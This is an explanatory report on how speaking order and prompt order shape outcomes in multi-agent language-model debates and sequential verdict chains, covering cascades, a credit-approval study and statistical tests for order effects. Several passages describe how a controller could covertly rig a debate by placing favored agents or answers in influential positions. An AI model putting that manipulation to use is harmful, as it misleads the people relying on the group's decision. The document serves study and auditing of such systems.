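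Giving the strong agent more influence can reduce accuracy because the weak agents are sometimes right when it is wrong. Weak agents told to accommodate others may drop a correct objection. Averaged over all the teams, the strong model scored 62.32 percent alone and the weak model 41.29 percent, but the debates scored more than 66 percent in either speaking order. If the team always adopted the strong agent's answer, it would score only what the strong model scores alone. The strong agent needs to resist bad arguments and accept good ones, and telling it to be less agreeable only approximates that.

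By contrast, telling the strong agent to be more extraverted, and so to present its reasoning assertively, lowered its influence by 3.04 points, and telling it to be reserved lowered its influence by 4.14 points.

The wording of the remedy may also matter. For one team, GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers tested a shorter instruction that named the trait without explaining how to act on it. The best of the eight personality settings with this wording made the strong agent less agreeable and gave 74.17 percent accuracy, which was no better than the 74.4 percent the same team averaged with no personality instructions.

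### Putting the correct answers last

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* that debates were more accurate when the correct answers came last, which seems to suggest the opposite. However, they varied the order in which answers appeared in the prompt, the text each agent reads before it responds. The agents did not speak one after another. Typically, ten agents first answered a question without seeing one another's work, then each read the collected answers and gave a revised one.

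One paper compares a fixed speaking order, a random order, one with the correct answers first and one with the correct answers last. The fixed and random orders did about equally well. The paper says in one sentence that putting the correct answers first worked best, but its charts and table show the highest accuracy when the correct answers came last.

Some of the gains were large. On logic puzzles that ask for the order of several objects, the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-3B rose from 41.2 to 64.0 percent. On questions about geometric shapes, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.2 to 89.6 percent. GPT-4o-mini gained only 3.2 points on the logic puzzles, but it already scored 87.2 percent with the ordinary order, so the gain removed a quarter of its errors.

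Agreement among the agents was a poor sign of accuracy. Final-round answers tended to be more alike when the correct answers were grouped, whether at the start or the end. Putting them at the start could therefore produce both more agreement and lower accuracy.

### Why the two results are compatible

Suppose agents P and Q would answer A when asked alone, and agent R would answer B, which is correct. In a sequential debate with R last, R reads two arguments for A before writing. If R then switches to A, the debate never contains an argument for B. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, R writes down B before it reads the other answers. B stays in the debate even when it is listed last, and that position makes readers more likely to adopt it.

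Speaking order determines whose arguments each agent reads before answering, so it affects which arguments the agents write. Prompt order, which the other experiment varied, affects how much weight readers give to arguments that already exist.

In a sequential debate, both effects can operate at once. The last speaker has just read the other agents' messages when it takes its first turn, so if models give extra weight to what they read last, that weighting adds to the pressure to agree. From the second round on, the same weighting can also help the last speaker, because its message is the most recent one when the first speaker answers again. Xu and colleagues measured only the combined result, in which the first speaker had the advantage.

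An earlier experiment suggests that prompt order matters mainly when agents say different things. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023) had two agents debate and varied whether each read its own previous answer before or after its partner's. The order made almost no difference when the agents ran at similar temperatures, the setting that controls how random their answers are, but it could make a significant difference when their temperatures were far apart.

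A controller would therefore use different tactics in the two protocols. In a sequential debate, it would let its favored agent speak first. If the agents first answer independently, it would put its favored answer last in the prompt they read. Requiring independent first answers prevents the first tactic but not the second. So does drawing the speaking order at random, if the controller can still arrange the prompt. Zhang and colleagues warn that developers could secretly bias a debate by giving favored agents the most influential positions.

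### Ordering answers without knowing which is right

The researchers could put the correct answers last only because they already knew them. Someone who uses a debate to find an answer can't do that. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a substitute that uses agreement among the agents as a sign of correctness:

1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. Each answer gets a consistency score based on how many other agents gave the same answer.
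3. The program sorts the answers from the lowest score to the highest, so the most common answer comes last.
4. Every agent reads the answers in that order and gives a revised answer.
5. If there is another round, the program recalculates the scores from the revised answers and sorts them again.

For example, if five agents answer A, A, B, C and D, each A matches one other answer and the rest match none. The prompt then lists B, C and D before the two A's.

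Putting the most common answer last helps when that answer is usually right, but when it is wrong, the method puts the error in the most influential position. A controller who can choose the agents can also exploit the method by adding copies of one model, which can make that model's answer the most common and so move it to the end.

The gains were smaller than when the correct answers came last. The table below gives accuracy in percent for three of the nine models. "Plain vote" means taking the most common of several independently sampled answers from one model, with no debate.

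| Model and task | Plain vote | Debate, ordinary order | Debate, most common answer last | Debate, correct answers last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic | 54.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, shapes | 28.8 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B, logic | 86.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B, shapes | 74.0 | 65.2 | 74.8 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, logic | 82.4 | 87.2 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
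| GPT-4o-mini, shapes | 66.4 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 76.0 |

The method improved on the ordinary debate in all six rows, but the plain vote did better than both in three of them. In those three, sorting the answers mostly undid harm caused by the debate. A plain vote also takes less compute and has no speaking order or prompt order to manipulate.

### How many late answers reverse an outcome

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many wrong answers it takes to overturn a correct majority if the wrong ones come last. They sampled 400 answers to each of three logic puzzles from Qwen2.5-7B and selected 40 correct and 40 incorrect ones. They then started with the correct answers, added incorrect ones after them and recorded how often the debate ended on the right answer. They also ran the test with the incorrect answers first. Each arrangement had 50 trials per puzzle, with these percentages correct:

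| Answers in the prompt, in order | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 correct | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| 40 correct, then 10 incorrect | 50 | 52 | 20 |
| 40 correct, then 20 incorrect | 22 | 32 | 8 |
| 40 correct, then 40 incorrect | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 40 incorrect, then 40 correct | 94 | 100 | 78 |

According to the paper's text, 20 late answers can change half of the outcomes, but in its detailed results ten were enough. A majority vote among the 50 original answers would have been right every time, by 40 votes to ten. When each side had 40 answers, the side that came last nearly always won, so the order alone could determine whether the outcome was almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong.

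Three puzzles are too few to estimate how common such reversals are. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B showed the same pattern, but both models are far weaker than the best current ones, and few real debates involve 50 agents. The test still points to a risk in any system that pastes many answers into one prompt, because whoever controls the order of those answers may be able to decide the outcome without a majority.

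### When speaking first doesn't help

Wu, Li and Li (2025) found in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* that debate order had no significant effect on accuracy. Their agents solved logic puzzles by working out which characters were knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) or spies (who may do either). In the standard setup, three agents independently assigned a role to every character, then discussed the characters one at a time, revised their assignments and voted on each role.

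"Debate order" here means the order in which the agents discussed the characters. The researchers compared a fixed sequence with one the agents agreed on. They did not test whether it mattered which agent spoke first, so their result doesn't contradict the first-speaker advantage.

Their evidence on the order of topics is also inconclusive. The estimated difference was 3.5 percentage points with a standard error of 1.9, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of about 7 points. For comparison, moving the strong agent changed accuracy by 2.3 points in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The models' ability mattered much more, and teams that started with more accurate answers finished with more accurate ones.

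The puzzle study helps explain why an early mistake can last. When an agent and most of its team started out wrong about a character's role, the agent ended up right in 34.4 percent of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0 percent with GPT-5 mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figure was only 3.6 percent in one of its teams. When agents started in a correct majority, every model ended up right more than 97 percent of the time. Wu, Li and Li also found that overturning a wrong majority was rare but contributed more to a team's accuracy than any other change of position. A late speaker that joins a wrong majority therefore removes one of the team's best chances of correcting it.

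In some tasks, the first speaker has no significant advantage. In *CalBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents schedule meetings, agents that spoke first had an average cost 1.84 above that of the best possible schedule, compared with 1.86 for agents that spoke later. The difference was not significant.

Speaking first can even be a handicap when agents have to satisfy one another's preferences. In *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026), three agents running on Qwen3.5-9B planned a sightseeing trip. They took turns speaking and could propose an itinerary for the other two to vote on. An accepted proposal replaced the current plan. Kikuta ran 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict and repeated each one three times so that every agent spoke first, second and third.

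When the agents wanted similar things, their speaking position made no significant difference. When their preferences at least partly conflicted, proposals from the second and third speakers passed more often than those from the first. Kikuta suggests that later speakers could use earlier proposals and votes to learn what the others would accept. The first speaker lacked this information, and most of its successful proposals came after it had asked the others what they wanted.

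Kikuta measured how often each speaker's proposals passed, not whose wishes the final itinerary reflected, so the result doesn't show that later speakers got better trips. For example, if the first speaker proposes a museum and loses the vote, the second may win by proposing the same museum and a park. The second speaker has the better record, although much of the plan came from the first.

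## Chains of agents that each give a verdict

Some protocols give each agent only one turn. Each agent reads the case and the earlier verdicts, then gives its own verdict, such as "approve" or "deny", and the last verdict is the output. An agent that gives up a correct answer can't return to it, as it could in a debate with several rounds. If the first agents are wrong, only later agents can correct them, and the later agents may have good reasons to agree with them.

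### How a cascade starts

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing one after another between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being better, and each person also has a private tip. All the tips are equally reliable. Suppose 99 tips favor B, but the one person whose tip favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A. That cancels her own tip for B, so she falls back on the 51 percent and picks A too. She would have picked A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people end up at A, although the tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

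*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines a cascade as a situation in which a person's action no longer depends on their private information. A cascade can form even if nobody values conformity. Each person makes the best choice they can from what they know, but because they ignore their own evidence, people who come later can't infer it from their choice.

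The same logic applies to a chain of AI agents that judge whether an applicant will repay a loan. Suppose repayment and default are equally likely, each agent has private evidence that is right 70 percent of the time, and the agents' errors are independent. Each agent sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. One piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the outcome it supports by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3.

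1. The first agent follows its evidence.
2. The second agent gives the same verdict if its evidence agrees. If its evidence conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and it follows its own, which is also how Banerjee treats ties between two people's evidence.
3. If the first two agents approve, the third approves too. Even when its own evidence favors denial, the odds of repayment are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or 70 percent.
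4. The third verdict therefore reveals nothing about the third agent's evidence. The fourth agent faces the same odds and also approves, as does everyone after it.
5. If the first two agents disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third agent starts afresh.

The first two agents are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. Since a split restarts the process, a long chain ends on the wrong verdict with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5 percent. Adding agents never brings the error below that. With nine agents, the error is 16.0 percent because a few chains have not yet settled on a verdict. A majority vote among nine agents that judge independently is wrong only 9.9 percent of the time, and among 25 such agents less than 2 percent.

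The result depends on how agents handle a tie. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that the second agent flips a coin when its evidence conflicts with the first verdict, which raises the chain's error to 24.7 percent. If the second agent always defers, the first agent decides for everyone and the chain is wrong 30 percent of the time. Telling agents to trust their own evidence in close cases could therefore halve the error.

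A controller can learn the agents' evidence by asking each of them separately beforehand. It can then order the agents to get any verdict that at least two of them support. For example, if two of nine agents have evidence for denying a loan, putting those two first makes all nine deny it.

Cascades are also fragile. They rest on the first two matching verdicts however many agents join, so a little new public information may break one. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for a chain of 1,000 people whose evidence is right 75 percent of the time. The chance of ending in the correct cascade was 81 percent with no public information and 98 percent when about ten public clues arrived along the way.

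### Where to put a more accurate agent

Suppose one agent's evidence is right 80 percent of the time, the others' is right 70 percent of the time, and all the agents know this. In a long chain, the error then depends on where the controller puts the better agent:

| Position of the better agent | Chain ends wrong |
|---|---|
| First | 20.0% |
| Second | 14.1% |
| Third | 17.4% |
| Fourth | 14.9% |
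| No better agent | 15.5% |

Putting the better agent first is worse than having no better agent. Its evidence changes the odds by a factor of 4, while each other agent's evidence changes them by a factor of 7/3, so the others all copy its verdict and their own evidence is never used. When the better agent goes second, the first agent has already revealed its evidence. If the two disagree, the odds are close enough to even that the third agent still follows its own evidence, so the chain gathers more information before agents start copying. Third place is bad because whenever the first two agents disagree, every agent after the third copies the third's verdict.

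If the first two agents agree on the wrong verdict, a later agent whose evidence is right 80 percent of the time cannot correct it. Its evidence would have to be right more than about 84.5 percent of the time to outweigh two matching verdicts.

The ablest member should also vote second in a committee of three that votes in turn and decides by majority. Alpern and Chen (2020), in *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries*, proved that when each voter's evidence simply points one way or the other, only this placement guarantees the verdict that all three pieces of evidence best support. When evidence also varies in strength, the voter of middle ability should go first, the ablest second and the weakest last. Alpern and Chen found that voting in the best order is more reliable than simultaneous voting when the voters' abilities differ enough, but less reliable when their abilities are similar.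 Xu and colleagues did not test putting the ablest agent second in their debates.

### How language models weigh earlier verdicts

Language models only roughly follow these calculations. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received one private clue and the verdicts of one to three advisers, and was told how accurate each source was. In an investment task, every source was right 70 percent of the time. When the evidence was equally balanced, the models followed their private clue in 61 percent of cases. If the second agent in the loan example did the same, a long chain would end in the wrong verdict about 23 percent of the time.

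An ideal reasoner would give every source a weight of 1. In the investment task, the models gave their private clue a weight of 0.85 and each adviser about 0.71. In a legal task where every source was right only 55 percent of the time, they gave their private clue 0.81 and each adviser about 1.55. The models therefore relied too heavily on earlier verdicts when those verdicts were least reliable.

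Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on investor herding, using language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on private information and decided more rationally than people had.

### The credit-approval experiment

In those experiments, the researchers controlled exactly what each agent knew. Bajaj and colleagues instead gave every agent the same loan application and a different role. They generated 5,760 synthetic applications, one for every combination of 12 names that signal ethnicity, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four agents running on the same model then judged each application in turn:

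- The Consumer Advocate emphasized the borrower's welfare and access to credit.
- The Data Scientist emphasized the numbers.
- The Regulator emphasized fair-lending rules.
- The Risk Manager emphasized possible losses.

Each agent saw the application and everything the earlier agents had written, including their reasons and stated confidence. The fourth agent's decision was final. The main text lists four open models, but the appendix has no results for one of them, Mistral 7B. The two Llama models went through all 24 orders, and Qwen 2.5 72B went through eight. The percentages of applications approved were:

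| Model | Orders | Strictest order | Most lenient order | Range in points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4 | 95.4 | 59.0 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5 | 93.2 | 21.7 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 21.5 | 80.7 |

Putting the Risk Manager first consistently gave the lowest approval rates, and putting the Data Scientist first gave the highest. With Llama 3B, approval rates were 85 to 95 percent for most orders that began with the Data Scientist or the Consumer Advocate, and 60 to 80 percent for most that began with the Risk Manager or the Regulator.

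Chance can't explain gaps of this size. If the 24 orders were equivalent, randomness in the answers would separate the highest and lowest approval rates by only about two points across 5,760 applications. Even with Llama 70B, at least 1,250 applicants would get a loan under the most lenient order but not under the strictest. The number of decisions that depend on the order may be much higher, because different people can be approved under two orders with the same approval rate.

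Bajaj and colleagues also report that cautious wording affected later agents. When an earlier agent described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable", Risk Managers further down the chain often treated it as a warning. Such phrases raised denial rates by 23 percent compared with neutral wording of the same facts.

### Ranges that do not match

The paper gives several other figures for the same order effect. The 59-point range is for Llama 3B, and the ranges of about 22 points are for the two large models. But the main text gives a range of 14 points for the 70B models and does not explain the difference.

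For small models, the main text gives approval rates from 67 to above 95 percent, but the appendix lists an order with a rate of 36.4 percent. Omitting that order from the main text would not explain the difference, because the appendix reports a standard deviation of 19 points across the 24 orders, which is too large if only one of them was below 67 percent.

The reported approval rates are inconsistent, but every version shows a large order effect. A chart caption gives Llama 3B's highest approval rate as 97.8 percent and its average as 81.4 percent, while the summary table gives 95.4 and 80.8. The chart shows the approval rate at each position in the chain, so the 97.8 may come from an agent that did not go last, but the appendix doesn't confirm this. The summary table is the best guide because it lists the model and the number of orders behind each range. However, it gives Qwen's range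 as 21.2 points, although the highest and lowest rates it lists for Qwen differ by 21.5.

### Parallel verdicts and a judge

In a second protocol, the four agents assessed each application without seeing one another's work, and a judge running on the same model read their outputs and decided. With Llama 3B, this protocol approved 98.3 percent of applications. It approved 95 percent of applicants with low credit scores and everyone with medium or high scores, whereas the chain had approved 73 percent of the low scorers and 88 percent of the high scorers. Approving almost everyone shrinks the gaps between demographic groups, so this system would pass a fairness test based only on those gaps even though it barely distinguishes good risks from bad.

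With Llama 70B, the judge approved 81.7 percent of applications, close to the chain's average of 83.1 percent. Its approval rate rose from 75 percent for low credit scores to 90 percent for high ones. The paper has no parallel results for Qwen.

Bajaj and colleagues blame the small judge, which they say tended to approve when the four agents disagreed. They do not report the verdicts the judge received, so it is unclear whether a majority vote would have been stricter. They also did not vary the order in which the judge read the four outputs.

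### Whether larger models make cascades worse

With small models, the agents in a chain agreed about 90 percent of the time, and later agents corrected about 20 percent of errors. With the large models, the agents agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time, and later agents corrected less than 0.1 percent of errors. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that cascades get stronger as models get larger, because larger models write more persuasive reasons and defer to them more readily.

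Near-total agreement can also arise without a cascade. The four agents ran on one model and read the same application, so they might have reached the same verdicts alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree with each other more, even when they answer separately and are wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The 9.9 percent error for nine independent agents is therefore a best case that real models are unlikely to reach.

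Researchers need each agent's verdict both alone and in the chain to tell copying from independent agreement. If two roles disagree on 15 percent of applications when they judge alone but on only 0.1 percent in the chain, one is copying the other. If they disagree on 0.1 percent in both settings, there is no cascade. The parallel protocol produced the independent verdicts, but the paper does not report how often those verdicts matched each other.

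The order effect offers an indirect test of whether agents copy earlier verdicts. If the agents in a chain almost always agree, the final verdict is almost always the same as the first agent's, and the first agent has no earlier verdicts to copy. The 21.7-point range for Llama 70B would then mean that some roles' approval rates are about 20 points higher than others' when they judge alone, and that this difference disappears when they judge later in the chain, which would be strong evidence of copying. But the appendix also states, without giving numbers, that the roles' approval rates were "much closer together" when they acted alone. It is hard to see how this could be true if both the near-total agreement and the 21.7-point range are correct.

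The data also don't support the claim that order matters at least as much in larger models. The larger models agreed more but depended less on the order, with the range falling from 59 points for the 3B model to about 22 for the large ones. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

In theory, more capable agents should lock in sooner and be right more often. If each agent's evidence in the loan example is right 90 percent of the time, the first two agents agree in 82 percent of cases instead of 58, and a long chain ends on the wrong verdict only 1.2 percent of the time. The chain still does worse relative to a majority vote than it did with less capable agents, because a majority of nine independent agents would be wrong 0.09 percent of the time. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) showed that if experts care about looking well informed,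 a committee of more capable ones may herd more and reach a worse decision.

In an experiment with newer models, the more capable ones herded less. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents recommend songs one after another. Each agent chose four titles from a list of 48, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents did this with no information about the others, providing the independent baseline that the credit experiment lacked. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, and in eight of those groups the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

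When the models saw the counts, all of them made recommendations that differed more from their independent choices. For all 13 models, when popular songs came first in the list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. More capable models tended to depart less from their independent choices. With popular songs first, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its departure was −0.85, where −1 would mean that a more capable model always departed less. With randomly ordered lists, the correlation was −0.55 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

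However, Hashemi and colleagues found that the language models, including the more capable ones, did not consistently recover from a bad start. In an earlier experiment with people, later choices moved back toward the independent ranking in 15 of 16 groups.

The models in the credit experiment date from 2024 and are far less capable than the best current models. The song experiment included newer ones, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its agents saw only counts, not one another's reasons. It therefore doesn't test the explanation proposed by Bajaj and colleagues, that larger models write more persuasive reasons.

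## Telling an order effect from run-to-run variation

Comparing one run in each of two orders can't establish an order effect, because two runs in the same order may also differ. Suppose three agents write the memo about the new software version and recommend release in 60 percent of runs, whatever order they work in. Two runs in different orders will still disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 percent.

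The same variation can make a controller look more powerful than it is. If the agents recommend release in 30 percent of runs whatever the order, a controller who tries all six orders once each has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one memo that recommends it. Running a single order six times would give the same chance.

### How much identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 software problems, repeating each of 12 setups ten times. Within a setup, the success rates of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results on single problems were much less predictable. In one setup, the agent solved about 53 percent of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5 percent all five times, so repeating the same setup gave mixed results on more than a third of them.

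Even with the temperature set to 0, one model's success rate still ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* also reports differences between runs at temperature 0, in conversations among several agents. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that Willison (2025) quotes in a blog post, attributes most such variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on demand, and batch size can change how the computer groups its additions. Because the computer rounds along the way, the results can differ in their last digits, which occasionally changes the word the model picks.

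Run-to-run variation differs between systems, so it has to be measured separately for each one. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) measured it by accident in a four-agent system for diagnosing rare diseases, where one agent ranks the possible diagnoses and the other three only add comments. Removing agents that could not affect the ranking still moved the share of patients whose correct diagnosis came first by up to 2.4 points. Other systems vary less. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and software tools, the standard deviation over three full runs was 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6.

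### Committees that magnify small differences

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested whether this instability comes only from the computing or also from the deliberation. Committees of five agents discussed 12 policy scenarios for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. In each round, every agent wrote an argument and stated its preference for each option as a number.

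To remove all randomness from the computing, researchers in one experiment ran the small model Qwen2.5-7B on a single graphics chip with every setting fixed, and exact reruns produced identical transcripts. They gave committees of agents 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rewordings and nine versions with different formatting. Every version kept the same facts, numbers and options, but the committees often reached different decisions. Decisions often varied less when the agents judged once, without deliberating. Some of the instability therefore existed before deliberation, which tended to magnify it.

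Repeated tests are still needed even when reruns give identical results. If the computing is fully repeatable and a reordered committee decides differently, the new order must have caused the change. But reordering agents changes much of what they read, and a change in formatting could be enough to alter a decision. The difference between two orders might disappear or reverse if someone reworded the task. An order effect is systematic only if it pushes results in the same direction across reruns or rewordings that keep the task's meaning.

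Shimao and colleagues measured how far apart the runs drifted. Let p̄ᵢ(t) be the average of the five agents' preferences in round t of run i. With R runs, the divergence is

D(t) = [2 / (R(R − 1))] × Σ ‖p̄ᵢ(t) − p̄ⱼ(t)‖, summed over all pairs of runs i < j.

D(t) is the average distance between two runs at round t. If one committee's average preferences are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another's are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the distance is about 0.14. The largest possible distance is about 1.41, which occurs when each committee puts all its weight on a different option. The growth rate, λ, is the slope of log D(t) from round 3 to round 20. A positive λ means the runs are moving apart roughly exponentially.

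In a second experiment, the committees used commercial models at temperature 0, and the researchers repeated each setup about 20 times without changing anything. The "uniform" committees ran entirely on GPT-4.1-mini, and the "mixed" ones on five models from four companies. In some committees, each agent also had a role, such as chair or advocate for welfare. The growth rates for one health scenario were:

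| Committee | Growth rate λ | Growth in D(t), rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| Uniform, with roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed, with roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

The last column follows from e^(17λ), since there are 17 steps between rounds 3 and 20. Roles made the uniform committee less stable but the mixed one more stable, so more variety among agents doesn't always make a committee less stable.

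In the health scenario, removing the chair's role, which was to synthesize the discussion, lowered the rate at which small differences grew more than removing any other role did. It also lowered the growth rate in the four other scenarios tested, though the evidence was weaker in most of them. Cutting the number of earlier arguments the agents could read from 15 to 3 lowered the rate in all four scenarios where this was tested, and cutting it to 1 did so in both scenarios tested. This suggests that small differences grow partly because agents keep reusing one another's arguments.

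The growth rate λ doesn't measure how often decisions differ. If runs start far apart and stay there, λ is zero even though the committees may disagree often. The experiments also didn't vary the order of the agents, so they don't show how large order effects are, only how much run-to-run variation an order effect might have to exceed.

### Where a small difference changes the decision

In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) looked for the places in a discussion where a small disturbance has lasting consequences. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, after scoring every possible token. In this experiment, it always chose the highest-scoring one. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, so a low margin means the top two tokens are nearly tied.

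The researchers replayed a five-agent discussion about health financing, disturbed the model's internal calculations at a single token, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8 percent) at low-margin positions and in none of the 2,560 trials at high-margin positions. Some of the disturbances were very large, but with the two largest sizes excluded, the text still changed in 142 of 3,840 low-margin trials and in none of the 1,920 high-margin ones. Disturbances designed to narrow the margin changed the text in 43 percent of trials, compared with 2.5 percent for those designed to widen it.

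Most changes in wording did not alter the outcome. The researchers continued 15 discussions in which a disturbance at a low-margin position had changed the text. All 15 transcripts remained different, but only four changes affected the committee's preferences or decision, and three of those four altered the final decision. A near-tie between tokens matters only if later agents, or the program that reads their preferences, use the changed text.

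The three changed decisions out of 15 can't show how often this happens in practice, because Shimao and Khern-am-nuai selected cases where the text had already changed and used artificial disturbances. The main experiment also used one 7-billion-parameter model and one scenario. Still, the result suggests how reordering could change a decision without favoring any agent. A new order changes the context in which the model scores every later token, so the model may choose differently when two tokens have nearly equal scores.

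### A test for order effects

A sound test compares the disagreement between orders with the disagreement within each order:

1. Keep the agents, instructions, input, settings and number of turns the same. Decide in advance what counts as a different result, such as a different recommendation.
2. Run every order, or a balanced subset in which each agent takes each position equally often.
3. Repeat each order several times. Mix the orders in time, so that a change on the provider's servers doesn't affect only one of them. If reruns are identical, use harmless rewordings as the repeats, with the same set for every order.
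4. Find the percentage of pairs of runs in the same order that disagree, then do the same for pairs in different orders.
5. Subtract the same-order rate from the different-order rate to get the excess disagreement.
6. Randomly shuffle the order labels among the runs thousands of times, recalculating the excess each time. If few shuffles give an excess as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

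This approach adapts a published method for testing whether changing a prompt affects a model. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) samples repeated answers to the original and changed prompts, compares the difference between them with how much answers to the same prompt vary, and tests that difference by shuffling answers between the two prompts. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) also separates the size of an effect from the evidence that it exists. The distinction matters because, with enough runs, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant.

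The numbers in this example are invented. Three AI agents, an engineer, a lawyer and a salesperson, edit the software memo ten times in each of the six possible orders. Every memo recommends either release or postponement.

| Order | Runs recommending release | Same-order pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, lawyer, salesperson | 9 of 10 | 20% |
| Lawyer, engineer, salesperson | 9 of 10 | 20% |
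| Lawyer, salesperson, engineer | 5 of 10 | 56% |
| Salesperson, lawyer, engineer | 5 of 10 | 56% |
| Engineer, salesperson, lawyer | 2 of 10 | 36% |
| Salesperson, engineer, lawyer | 2 of 10 | 36% |

Ten runs make 45 pairs. In the first row, the one memo that recommends postponement disagrees with each of the other nine, so 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 20 percent. Across all six orders, an average of 37 percent of pairs of runs in the same order disagree. Of the 1,500 pairs of runs in different orders, 796 disagree, or 53 percent, which is 16 percentage points higher. Fewer than 1 in 100 random shuffles would give an excess this large, so the order effect is probably real. Someone who compared single runs and attributed the whole 53 percent to order would greatly overstate the effect.

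Suppose there are only two possible results, and runs in one order end in a recommendation to release with probability p, while runs in another do so with probability q. Two runs in different orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs in the same order disagree with an average probability of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The excess is the difference between these, (p − q)². If p is 80 percent and q is 30 percent, the excess is 25 percentage points, but if they are 60 and 50 percent, it is only 1 point. Reliably detecting the difference between 60 and 50 percent takes nearly 400 runs in each order.

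The number of runs needed to test every order grows quickly with the number of agents. Three agents have 6 orders, four have 24 and five have 120, so ten runs of each order take 60, 240 and 1,200 runs for a single input. Four agents A, B, C and D can instead use the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each agent takes every position once and comes directly after every other agent once, and ten repeats take only 40 runs. In the credit-approval experiment, Bajaj and colleagues used eight of the 24 orders for their largest model, with each role going first twice and last twice. A balanced subset can reveal the effect of position, but it may miss the order with the most extreme effect, which a controller might look for.

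If another model judges the results, its mistakes add noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* had a judge score the same outputs three times and found standard deviations of 0.8 to 0.95 points. Mistakes that are equally common in every order don't create excess disagreement, but they can hide it. If the judge misreads one recommendation in ten at random, the measured excess is 64 percent of the true excess.

### What the published experiments leave uncertain

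Xu and colleagues ran their debate experiment at temperature 0 and used 40 matched comparisons instead of repeating runs in the same order. The strong agent's average gain in influence was statistically significant in all four of their tests (p < 0.001), so that effect is convincing. The accuracy gap for any one pair of models is less certain, because each comparison used only about 200 questions and commercial models' outputs can vary even at temperature 0.

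Bajaj and colleagues ran the credit applications at temperature 0.7 and report one approval rate for each order. The gaps between those rates are too large to be chance. But without repeated runs of each order, nobody can tell which applicants were denied because of the order and which might have received a different verdict if the same order were run again.

Zhang and colleagues repeated each arrangement of answers in the prompt 20 times in their main comparison, which gives much better evidence about run-to-run variation. Fixed and random arrangements did about equally well, but this doesn't show that order is harmless, because the effects of good and bad orders can cancel out when averaged over many random arrangements.

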